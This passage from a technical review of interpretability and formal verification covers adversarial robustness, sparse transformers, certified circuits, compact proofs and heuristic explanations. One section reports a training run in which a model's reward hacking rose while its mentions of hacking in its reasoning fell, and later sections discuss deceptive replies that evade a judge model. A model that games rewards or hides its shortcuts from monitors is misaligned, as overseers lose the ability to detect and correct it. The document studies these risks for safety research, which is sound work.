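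Yang and colleagues' *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020) also argues against an unavoidable trade-off. It found that any two CIFAR-10 pictures with different labels differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attacker can change a pixel by only 0.031. Some function therefore labels all these pictures correctly, even after any change the attacker could make.

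This result is weaker than it sounds because a sample from the distribution in the theorem would pass the same test. With 10,000 noisy features, almost any two examples differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, yet no classifier for that distribution is both accurate and robust on new examples. The distances between pictures in a collection therefore show that a perfect rule exists for that collection, but not that the rule would work on new pictures.

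A different kind of evidence comes from networks that nobody trained to be robust. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 classifiers of ImageNet photographs and fitted this formula to the largest pixel change that an attack needed:

size = (4.3 ln(1 − accuracy) + 8.5) × 10⁻²

By this formula, it takes a change of about 0.046 to fool a classifier with 60 per cent accuracy, but only 0.016 to fool one with 80 per cent accuracy. Su and colleagues suggest that a network must respond to small differences to distinguish similar breeds of dog, and that an attacker can exploit this sensitivity. But the 18 networks also differed in design, so the formula describes a pattern among them and doesn't predict what would happen to one network as its accuracy improved.

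Gorton and Lewis offer another explanation for the loss of accuracy. If adversarial training reduces superposition, it also reduces the number of features the network can store. A larger network should then recover some of the accuracy, whereas under the theorem a larger network would not help. The accuracy gains between 2018 and 2024 fit Gorton and Lewis's explanation better, although the extra training images may account for much of them.

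### More readable gradients

Part of what users gain in return for the lost accuracy is visible in images of the network's gradients. Tsipras and colleagues calculated the gradient of the network's loss for each pixel and displayed the results as an image. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed the edges of objects. The researchers did not smooth the images or filter out strange-looking parts.

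The next attacks could change the pictures much more than attacks during training could, by a Euclidean distance of up to 4.7 on CIFAR-10 instead of about 0.3. Attacks on an ordinary network still produced a noisy version of the original, but attacks on a robust network produced something that a person could often recognise as an example of the wrong class. A perturbation that changes the robust network's answer from "dog" to "cat" can therefore be an explanation in human terms, because a person can see which parts of the picture became more like a cat.

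This supports the claim that the gradients are easier to read, but the main evidence is a set of example images that the researchers judged by eye. They did not test whether the gradients helped people predict a network's answers. A gradient also describes only how the loss responds to tiny changes around one picture, so even a clear one leaves most of the network's behaviour unexplained.

### Networks with few connections

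Adversarial training and concept bottlenecks restrict what a network may respond to, while another approach limits its connections so that a researcher has fewer to trace. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on computer code and forced most of their weights to be zero. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

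In one task, the model had to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, and a person can follow every step of how it did so. Early in the network, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single marks from double ones. A later component used the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determined the closing mark.

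To measure the benefit, the researchers removed as many components as they could while keeping good performance on each of several simple tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary dense models with a similar loss on general text prediction. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. More accurate circuits needed more connections.

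The sparse models predicted text as well as the dense ones they were compared with, but needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits simpler and the predictions worse. A larger model gave a better combination of simple circuits and accurate predictions, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the largest language models have many thousands of times as many.

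A simple circuit for one task may also leave out what the same weights do on other inputs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights across different inputs. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. Since the zero weights need no explanation, this covers a large part of the network. But explaining each weight does not by itself explain what thousands of them do together.

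Gao and colleagues also tried to avoid the loss of performance by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. They added linear maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two models at each layer, and trained the pair to predict text well even when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through. A company could then keep using the efficient dense model and study the sparse one. The results are preliminary, and researchers would have to check that each circuit found in the sparse model also explains the dense model's behaviour.

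For text prediction, the evidence so far suggests that making a model readable worsens its performance or increases the compute it needs. This doesn't refute Rudin, who claims only that the trade-off isn't necessary, but nobody has produced a general language model that is fully readable and takes as little compute to run as an ordinary one.

### Keeping chosen facts readable

A developer who needs to check only certain facts can pay much less. Dingeto, whose audit found that a released verbalizer's scores hardly depended on specific claims, proposed training the explained model itself so that chosen content stays easy to read from its activations. He calls the method RECAP. It attaches simple linear predictors, or heads, to one layer and trains them together with the model:

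total loss = L_LM + w·L_heads

L_LM measures how badly the model predicts the next token, L_heads measures how badly the heads predict the chosen facts, and w sets their relative importance. Unlike a concept bottleneck, RECAP doesn't force the rest of the computation to pass through these facts.

In artificial stories built from a fixed template, the facts were details such as a character's name or location. Independently trained probes read every chosen detail correctly once the story had mentioned it. L_LM rose by 0.001 nats. A nat is the unit of L_LM when it uses natural logarithms, and an increase of 0.01 nats means the model typically gives the correct next token about 1 per cent less probability.

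Dingeto repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. The chosen facts were whether particular common words had occurred in the last 64 tokens, and which token stood eight places back. The last column of the table shows how often a new probe ranks a case where a word is present above one where it is absent, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

| Chosen words | Weight w | Extra loss (nats) | Probe score |
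|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64, balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512, balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

"Balanced" means that the loss gives rare words more weight. Without this weighting, the heads for 512 words scored well in training by always predicting that a word was absent, and new probes extracted no additional information.

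The figure of 0.010 comes from three pairs of training runs and has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.034, so the true effect could be zero or more than three times the estimate. With 512 words, the model gives the correct token roughly 13 to 18 per cent less probability, which is a serious drop in performance. Dingeto attributes this larger drop to fitting so many targets into 768 dimensions, but the 512-word runs also used ten times the weight w, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the number of words.

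Developers would have to keep using the heads during training to preserve the gain. When Dingeto continued training without them, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps, and after 2,000 steps the probes did little better than on an ordinary model. Using the heads at every tenth step preserved much of the gain, though he didn't measure how much this worsened the model's predictions.

RECAP's benefit is useful but limited to words on the chosen list. Dingeto simulated an adversary who replaces a true word in a description of an activation with a false one that still lets the description reconstruct the activation well. A probe on the RECAP model ranked true words above these false ones 95 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent on the ordinary model.

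Anybody could also find the chosen facts by searching the text. An auditor would rather know whether a model has recognised that it is being tested or intends to deceive, but nobody has reliable labels for those states to train the heads on. Even when a fact is readable, the model may not use it, since changing the activations at the monitored layer barely affected the model's behaviour. RECAP therefore makes it easy to check what an activation contains, but does little to explain why the model answers as it does.

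### Penalising the text that people read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is their most readable explanation. Developers may want to train on it directly, for instance by penalising a model whenever it writes about taking a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

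*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures on reward hacking from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Reward hacking is when a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. During training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

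As a rough calculation, suppose that the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, from 100 to 126. The number of unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged progress by counting suspicious words would see a drop of more than half, even though hacks had become more common.

Models often learn more shortcuts during training even without such a penalty, so the 26 per cent rise may have had another cause. The decline in mentions of hacking is easier to explain, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning. Both runs were small and neither produced a released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

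Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A drawback of this policy is that developers cannot use clues in the reasoning to train shortcuts away. They have to find and penalise shortcuts by other means, such as examining the finished solutions.

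## Proofs and certificates about network behaviour

A certificate usually states that for every input x′ in a set Ω, the network's output f(x′) has a property P. Whoever wants the proof must specify Ω and P first.

For an image classifier, Ω usually contains every image whose pixels are all within ε of the corresponding pixels in one photograph, and P is the claim that the "dog" score is higher than all the others. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It can return a proof, return a counterexample, or run out of time, which isn't evidence for or against P.

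Researchers have also proved statements where Ω is the set of all possible inputs to a small arithmetic task, all values that the disabled part of a network could take, or all collections of photographs that differ from a given one by a single picture. The phrase "provably robust" therefore means little unless the reader knows what Ω contains.

### Bounding a small network

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

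h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), m = h₁ − h₂

Here m is the "dog" score minus the "fox" score, so the answer is "dog" whenever m is positive. At the input (0.5, 0.5), m is 1. Suppose an attacker can change each of its two values by up to ε = 0.3, so both stay between 0.2 and 0.8.

The simplest method passes these intervals through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.4 and 1.6, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.6 and 0.6. So h₁ is at least 0.4, h₂ is at most 0.6, and m is at least −0.2, which doesn't prove that m is positive. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.2, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.8.

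Linear bounds avoid some of this by keeping the inputs in the formula. When z lies between −0.6 and 0.6, ReLU(z) never exceeds 0.5z + 0.3. The first neuron's input is always positive, so its ReLU changes nothing. Therefore

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.3 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.3

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0.2, where it equals 0.1. Since this is positive, the answer is "dog" for every allowed input. CROWN, a standard method, works this way through many layers.

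A verifier can also split the problem according to whether the second neuron is on or off. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then m = 2x₂, and otherwise m = x₁ + x₂. In both cases, m is at least 0.4, the true minimum.

| Method | Lower bound on m | Proves "dog" for ε below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − 4ε | 0.25 |
| Linear bounds | 1 − 3ε | 0.33 |
| Splitting | 1 − 2ε | 0.5 |

At ε = 0.5 the attacker can reach (0, 0), where the scores tie, so no method could do better than splitting.

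Only one neuron needed splitting here, but k such neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that verification is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect any method to be fast on every network. Modern verifiers split only where the linear bounds fail, and they stop at a time limit.

The difficulty of verification depends mainly on how many neurons could be either on or off. The largest network in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) had about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million weights. Its developers had trained it specifically to make verification easier, and it classified only handwritten digits or the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Even so, many questions about it reached the time limit of 60 seconds each.

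### Certifying by adding noise

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier f into a new, smoothed classifier g without analysing the weights. It makes many noisy copies of a picture by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, then runs f on each copy. The most common answer becomes g's answer.

Suppose f answers "dog" on the noisy copies with probability at least p_A, and gives any other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g then answers "dog" for every picture within a Euclidean distance of

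R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The formula comes from working out how quickly the vote could change. Moving the picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the "dog" copies from the rest, and the cloud moves straight across it. The probability of "dog" then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), while the probability of the runner-up rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). These probabilities are about 0.61 and 0.39 at d = 0.5, and they become equal at d = R.

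The certificate applies only to g. A much smaller perturbation might still fool f. The certificate also depends on sampling. If f labels all 1,000 noisy copies "dog", one can be 99.9 per cent confident only that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, this limits R to about 1.23, and 10,000 copies would raise the limit only to 1.60. More noise increases R for given probabilities, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify, which lowers p_A.

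Network size limits smoothing only because larger networks take more computation to run many times. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) applied a variant of smoothing to ResNet-101, a full-sized photograph classifier, and to the language model GPT-2 Small, both of which are far too large for exact verifiers.

### Which inputs are enough

Proofs can come closer to giving a reason for a network's answer by identifying which inputs are enough to fix it, whereas a proof that the answer is stable gives no reason for it. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applied this idea to neural networks. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. The set is minimal, meaning that removing any input from it would break the guarantee.

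An example in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) is a small decision tree that predicts whether somebody will read or skip an item. It predicts "read" if the item is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. Write this as

x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃)

and take an item for which all three are true, (1, 1, 1). Fixing x₁ and x₂ at 1 is enough to guarantee "read", and so is fixing x₁ and x₃. No single input is enough, and neither is the pair x₂ and x₃, because x₁ could still change. The abductive explanations are therefore {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}.

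A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that can be changed to produce a different answer. Here, changing x₁ alone is enough, and so is changing x₂ and x₃ together, but changing only x₂ or only x₃ is not. The contrastive explanations are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}.

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The minimal hitting sets of the minimal changes, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, are the abductive explanations, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Likewise, the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations are the minimal changes. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that this duality holds in general.

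If a set S shares no member with some change, making that change while holding S fixed gives a different answer, so S isn't enough. Conversely, if S isn't enough, some alteration outside S changes the answer, and that alteration contains a minimal change that shares no member with S.

Ignatiev and colleagues give "short and new" as the only explanation for "read", but the tree also predicts "read" for every short item by a known author. The duality shows that an explanation is missing. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that an input belongs to some explanation exactly when it belongs to some minimal change. The author belongs to the minimal change {x₂, x₃}, so at least one explanation must include the author.

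A program can find one explanation by freeing the inputs one at a time and using a verifier to check whether the answer can now change. An input stays free only if the answer can't change. This takes one query per input. Finding the smallest explanation can take exponentially many queries, and the 2018 method uses counterexamples to guide the search. In the example, it starts by fixing nothing and might find that changing x₁ alters the answer. It then tries fixing {x₁}, finds that changing x₂ and x₃ together still alters the answer, and tries {x₁, x₂}, which is enough to fix the answer. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that collecting minimal changes first often takes less computation than searching for the smallest explanation directly.

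For images, researchers usually let the free pixels vary only within ε. The two-input network shows how this extends robustness verification. With ε = 0.6, an attacker can change the answer at (0.5, 0.5). But if x₂ stays at 0.5, m can't fall below 0.4 however x₁ moves. Fixing only x₁ isn't enough, because x₂ = −0.1 makes m equal to −0.2. So {x₂} is the only abductive explanation.

### Faster explanations that are still large

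De Palma and colleagues made the search up to 16 times as fast on small networks. For a network with 100 hidden neurons that classifies traffic signs, the average time per picture fell from 477 to 30 seconds. Successive queries differ by only a few pixels, so their program reuses the verifier's neuron splits from the previous query. It also starts looking for a counterexample from the previous near miss, changing only the newly freed pixels.

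Computing an explanation for their largest network still took an average of 74 minutes per handwritten digit. The explanation included about 457 of the 784 pixels. The verifier had found a counterexample for 207 of these and had run out of time on the other 249 or so. These figures come from only three digits.

De Palma and colleagues keep the undecided pixels separate from those proven to matter. They also leave the undecided pixels free in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. Under the older definition, the same network took about four hours per digit, and the search found no counterexamples.

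A list of 457 pixels is a guarantee, but a person can hardly use it as an explanation. In one digit, the pixels with counterexamples outlined a recognisable change into another digit, which is more helpful. Whether people can understand an explanation depends on the inputs. For example, "short and by a known author" is readable because the tree's inputs already had meanings.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gains speed by freeing many pixels at once. Its linear bounds allow this because they add up the most that each pixel could lower the result. Testing the pixels separately wouldn't be enough, because changes that are harmless alone can matter together, as with x₂ and x₃ in the decision tree. In the two-input network with ε = 0.45, the linear bound is 0.55 at the original input. Freeing x₁ can lower it by 0.225 and freeing x₂ by 0.675, so only x₁ can safely vary.

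The explanation, {x₂}, is correct but larger than necessary, because splitting proves that the answer is fixed for ε = 0.45 even when both inputs vary. By accepting explanations that may be too large, Boumazouza and colleagues obtained the first explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* also accepts larger explanations at first, by starting with a smaller, simplified network. Any set of inputs that is enough to fix the simplified network's answer is also enough for the original. The method then refines the simplified network until the set is minimal.

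### Shorter proofs from understanding

These methods use a proof to produce an explanation, whereas *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation to shorten a proof.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check every one. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of them.

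Each network has a single attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. The researchers found that a number's weight is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of one, so 40 gets nearly twelve times the weight of 38. The head then copies the numbers it has weighted, and the largest dominates the output.

The first shortcut works because the head computes a weighted average, so an input with many different numbers behaves like a mixture of simpler inputs. To prove that the network is right on (5, 12, 40, 7), it's enough to check simpler inputs that end in 7, have 40 as their largest number, and contain at most one other number, either 5 or 12. Checking every simpler input of this kind covers all 16.8 million inputs. The proven accuracy is lower than the true accuracy because the proof counts an input as wrong whenever one of its checks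 fails.

Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. A number's weight depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the input, so a proof can group all the numbers well below the maximum and check only the worst case in each group.

| Proof | Proven accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
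| Also group small numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 34.9% | 2 million |

The averaging trick in the table keeps a bound from combining worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one part of a score is f = 10y and another is g = −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is −0.1 or 0.1. Their sum is z, so it is never below −0.1. Minimising each part separately gives 0 and −10.1, for a bound of −10.1, but the first minimum requires y = 0 and the second requires y = 1. Moving the average of g over z, which is −10y, into f changes the two parts to 0 and z, and the bound becomes −0.1. It helps to know in advance that g varies mostly with y, and the researchers knew this about the network's parts from studying its mechanism.

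A proof must allow for the most harmful values that the unexplained parts of the network could take, whereas a circuit test would set those parts to zero or to average values. An inaccurate explanation therefore forces the proof to allow for more harm, which loosens the bound. Gross and colleagues found that proofs assuming a number's weight depends only on its size gave tighter bounds for networks in which that was more nearly true. For the class of proofs with the clearest trend, how nearly the assumption held accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds.

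The proof also showed where their understanding was incomplete. They had no detailed account of how the weights perform the copying step, and they could not find a way to bound it without heavy computation. Elsewhere, they simplified several matrices separately and assumed the small errors would combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there may often be no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in practice. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, concludes in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable, because a proof must bound every interaction.

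The theorem concerns average accuracy, so a proven 95.3 per cent allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers, though the true number was nearer 13,000. One still has to run the network on a given input to find out whether it is right.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extends the method to networks that combine two elements of a group, for example two ways of reordering four or five objects. The study turned its own explanation of these networks and an earlier one into proofs, and its own gave tighter bounds with less computation. Comparing proofs in this way is a better test of competing explanations than judging which sounds more convincing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it. So far, researchers have used compact proofs only on small networks with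 exactly defined tasks.

### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit that matches the network on sampled pictures may stop matching it if those pictures change slightly. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) place a copy of the circuit next to the full network and give both the same input. A verifier must prove that their outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance for every picture in Ω. If the proof succeeds, the program removes another component and repeats the check.

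| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held throughout Ω | Time, sampling | Time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the circuits found with proofs held throughout Ω and were only slightly larger than those found without proofs. The method takes thousands of times as much computing and works only for networks small enough for a verifier to handle.

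Hadad and colleagues also addressed the arbitrary choice of values for components outside the circuit. For CIFAR-10, only 46 per cent of circuits found by setting these components to zero matched the network under every combination of values the components could have for inputs in Ω. With average values, 33 per cent did. Circuits found with a proof always matched, but each took about 90 minutes to find.

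Proofs don't remove the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found, in which several circuits match one network perfectly. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with six components whose outputs it combines by XOR:

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂ ⊕ x₂

The total is always x₂. The first component alone computes x₂, and so do the second and fourth together, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Both circuits match the network on every input, and neither contains a smaller circuit that also does.

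Adding a component can also spoil a circuit. In the example, adding the second component to the first gives x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong. If adding components never does this, the duality from abductive explanations applies again, and the smallest circuit is the smallest hitting set of the "blocking sets", groups of components that no valid circuit can leave out entirely. Hadad and colleagues proved that adding components never spoils a circuit under certain combinations of their two guarantees.

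### What Certified Circuits guarantees

Anani and colleagues certify that a circuit doesn't depend too much on the examples used to find it. Given a collection of crocodile photographs, for example, their method deletes each one with probability 0.6 and runs any circuit-finding algorithm on the rest. It does this 1,000 times. A component goes into the circuit if it appears in more than 95 per cent of the runs, and stays out if it is absent from more than 95 per cent. The method treats the remaining components as undecided and leaves them out of the circuit too.

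Now replace one photograph. In 60 per cent of runs the new photograph is among those deleted, so it makes no difference. A component's share can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from 95 to 55 per cent, which is still a majority. With two replacements the share could fall by 64 points. In general, the number of changes that can't overturn the majority is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

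where τ is the 95 per cent threshold, p_del is the probability of deletion, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here r is 1, the standard setting for photographs. Larger collections tolerate more deletion, and Anani and colleagues reached an r of 59 in some experiments. The probabilities are estimates from samples, so the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

Anani and colleagues state that the circuit itself stays unchanged, but the formula guarantees only that the majority verdict on a component can't reverse. Suppose a component appears in every run, and the new photograph would make the method drop it whenever that photograph is present. Its share of runs would fall to 60 per cent, so a second analysis with the same threshold would class it as undecided.

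The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and classified pictures of their own class better. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, they classified 94 per cent correctly, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary circuits and 7 per cent for the full ResNet-101. These scores are weak evidence of faithfulness because the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. The certified circuits must also have given a different output from the full network on at least 87 per cent of the ImageNet-A pictures.

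Stability also doesn't show that a circuit's human label is right. If nearly all the crocodile photographs include water, components that respond to water will appear in almost every run, and replacing one photograph won't remove them. The circuit would qualify for a certificate, but "crocodile" would be a misleading name for it. The method does remove some accidental associations. For digital watches, the undecided components responded mostly to hands and wrists, while the included ones responded to watch faces. But it can only detect associations that vary within the collection. Anani and colleagues warn that people might mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the network, and they limit the guarantee to a specific set of changes and a specific collection.

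### Stating a human concept formally

Gross and colleagues point out that their kind of theorem can cover any aspect of performance that can be formally specified. This includes finding the largest of four numbers, but not labelling every photograph of a dog "dog", because nobody can write down the set of all dog photographs.

The pictures within ε of one photograph are a substitute for that set. Using them this way requires a person to have labelled the photograph, and it assumes that small changes don't alter what the photograph shows. That assumption failed for some of the attacks that Bartoldson and colleagues studied, and in such cases a certificate would guarantee an answer that people might reject.

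"The model never deceives its users" is harder to state formally, mainly because of its condition on the outputs. To deceive people is, roughly, to lead them to believe something that one takes to be false. A formal version therefore has to specify what the model takes to be false and what a reader would come to believe, and neither can be looked up in the network's file. The inputs are a lesser obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, which is far too many to check but is still an exactly defined set.

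Any proof would need a substitute for this condition. One option is to require that no reply contradict a database of facts, but this would rule out honest mistakes and allow replies that mislead by selecting true facts. Another is to require that a probe for falsehood stay below some value whenever the model asserts something. The guarantee would then be only as strong as the evidence that the probe detects what the model represents as false, and that evidence would come from experiments on a limited set of examples.

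A second model could also judge whether each reply is deceptive. Suppose this judge misses 2 per cent of the deceptive replies in a test collection, and somebody proves that it would flag none of the replies the first model could give. Deceptive replies could still be common, because they could all be of the sort that the judge misses. If developers train the model until the proof succeeds, they may push it towards deceptive replies of that sort, much as Google's accidental penalty reduced mentions of shortcuts without reducing the shortcuts.

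The proof can be unreadable, since a computer can check it. But people have to understand the statement it proves and have reason to think the statement captures what they care about. For a concept like deception, that reason can't come from the proof.

Narrower conditions are easier to state. For example, if commands have an exact grammar, a developer could try to prove that a model never outputs one that deletes files outside a given folder. Such a proof would rule out that one harmful act regardless of how the model arrives at its outputs. But for conditions this simple, an ordinary program that checks each command before running it gives the same protection without a proof about the network.

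## Mathematical explanations that no person needs to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants explanations of neural networks that, like some computer-checked proofs, may be impossible for a person to follow, though they don't have to be proofs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the goal as full understanding by an algorithm, whereas most interpretability research aims for partial understanding by people. The explanation would be a mathematical description of the network's structure, possibly as large as the network itself, and a program would use it to estimate how often the network behaves in a certain way.

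ARC is mainly interested in behaviour too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a slow, careful AI system can classify any output of a model as catastrophic or harmless. Developers could then train the model to make catastrophic outputs less likely, but they would need to know how likely such outputs are. Running the model on a million random inputs is little help if only one input in a trillion leads to a catastrophic output.

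Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of inputs needed for the estimate. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but about 3 million are enough for a rough estimate of the three separate probabilities. Multiplying those probabilities can give the wrong answer if the conditions are not independent. If the second and third always accompany the first, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

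### Assuming no structure by default

ARC rejects even compact proofs for large networks because such proofs have to bound every interaction. The underlying problem is that the absence of structure is hard to prove. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. A proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a total as far as 100 from zero. But if the signs are independent, like coin flips, the total will usually be within 2 of zero.

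ARC therefore assumes that there is no structure until somebody points some out, and calls the resulting account a heuristic explanation. For instance, treating the decimal digits of π as random gives the estimate that one in ten of them is 0. New information can overturn a heuristic estimate. ARC gives the example of this circuit, in which each input is true half the time:

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃)

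Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so treating the two as independent gives an estimate of 1/16 for the whole circuit. Accounting for the x₂ that both brackets contain raises the estimate to 1/8, which is correct.

Researchers who study circuits already reason like this. When they find that one curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one, they assume that no other neuron cancels the signal unless they have found one that does. ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation for small transformers, previously studied by Gross and colleagues, that output the largest of several numbers. Its estimates of their accuracy were much closer to the truth than the proven lower bounds. Unlike a proven lower bound, though, a heuristic estimate can be too high as well as too low, and how far to trust it depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for structure.

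### Surprise accounting

A good proof is short and gives a tight bound. For heuristic explanations, ARC proposes a single score, measured in bits, where an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p):

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the details of the explanation that work out for no known reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew only the explanation. An explanation with a lower total is better.

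ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The two halves of the circuit process the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but its output is true for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
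| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as unpredictable as a coin flip, so each contributes one bit. An OR gate is true for three of the four combinations of its two inputs, so knowing that the gate is an OR leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) bits. Specifying the OR takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND.

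Every gate input in one half of the circuit has a counterpart in the other half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair passes through a NOT gate, so the two are always opposite. In later layers, either both pass through a NOT gate or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so describing this pattern takes 15 bits. If one still treats the choice between AND and OR as random, each layer halves the correlation between counterparts, from −1 at the start to −0.125 at the final gate. That gate is then true with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. Including the pattern lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit.

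This pattern becomes useful once somebody notices that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Together, the two patterns make one half the negation of the other, so the circuit computes "A or not A", which is always true. The seven pairs of gates take 7 bits and leave nothing more to explain. ARC had built the circuit by filling in one half at random and attaching its negation, so it had no reason to expect a better explanation.

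A lookup table of all 256 outputs would take 256 bits and leave no surprise, so for this circuit it is no better than no explanation. For a network that has memorised arbitrary facts, such as strangers' birthdays, there may be no explanation with a lower total, and ARC then accepts the table as good enough. If a network can add numbers it has never seen, a table of its answers is a poor explanation, because a description of how it adds would take far fewer bits.

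People can follow the 23-bit explanation, but this doesn't improve its score. ARC therefore needs good explanations to exist and a program to be able to find them, but it doesn't need Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand how networks generalise.

### The matching sampling principle

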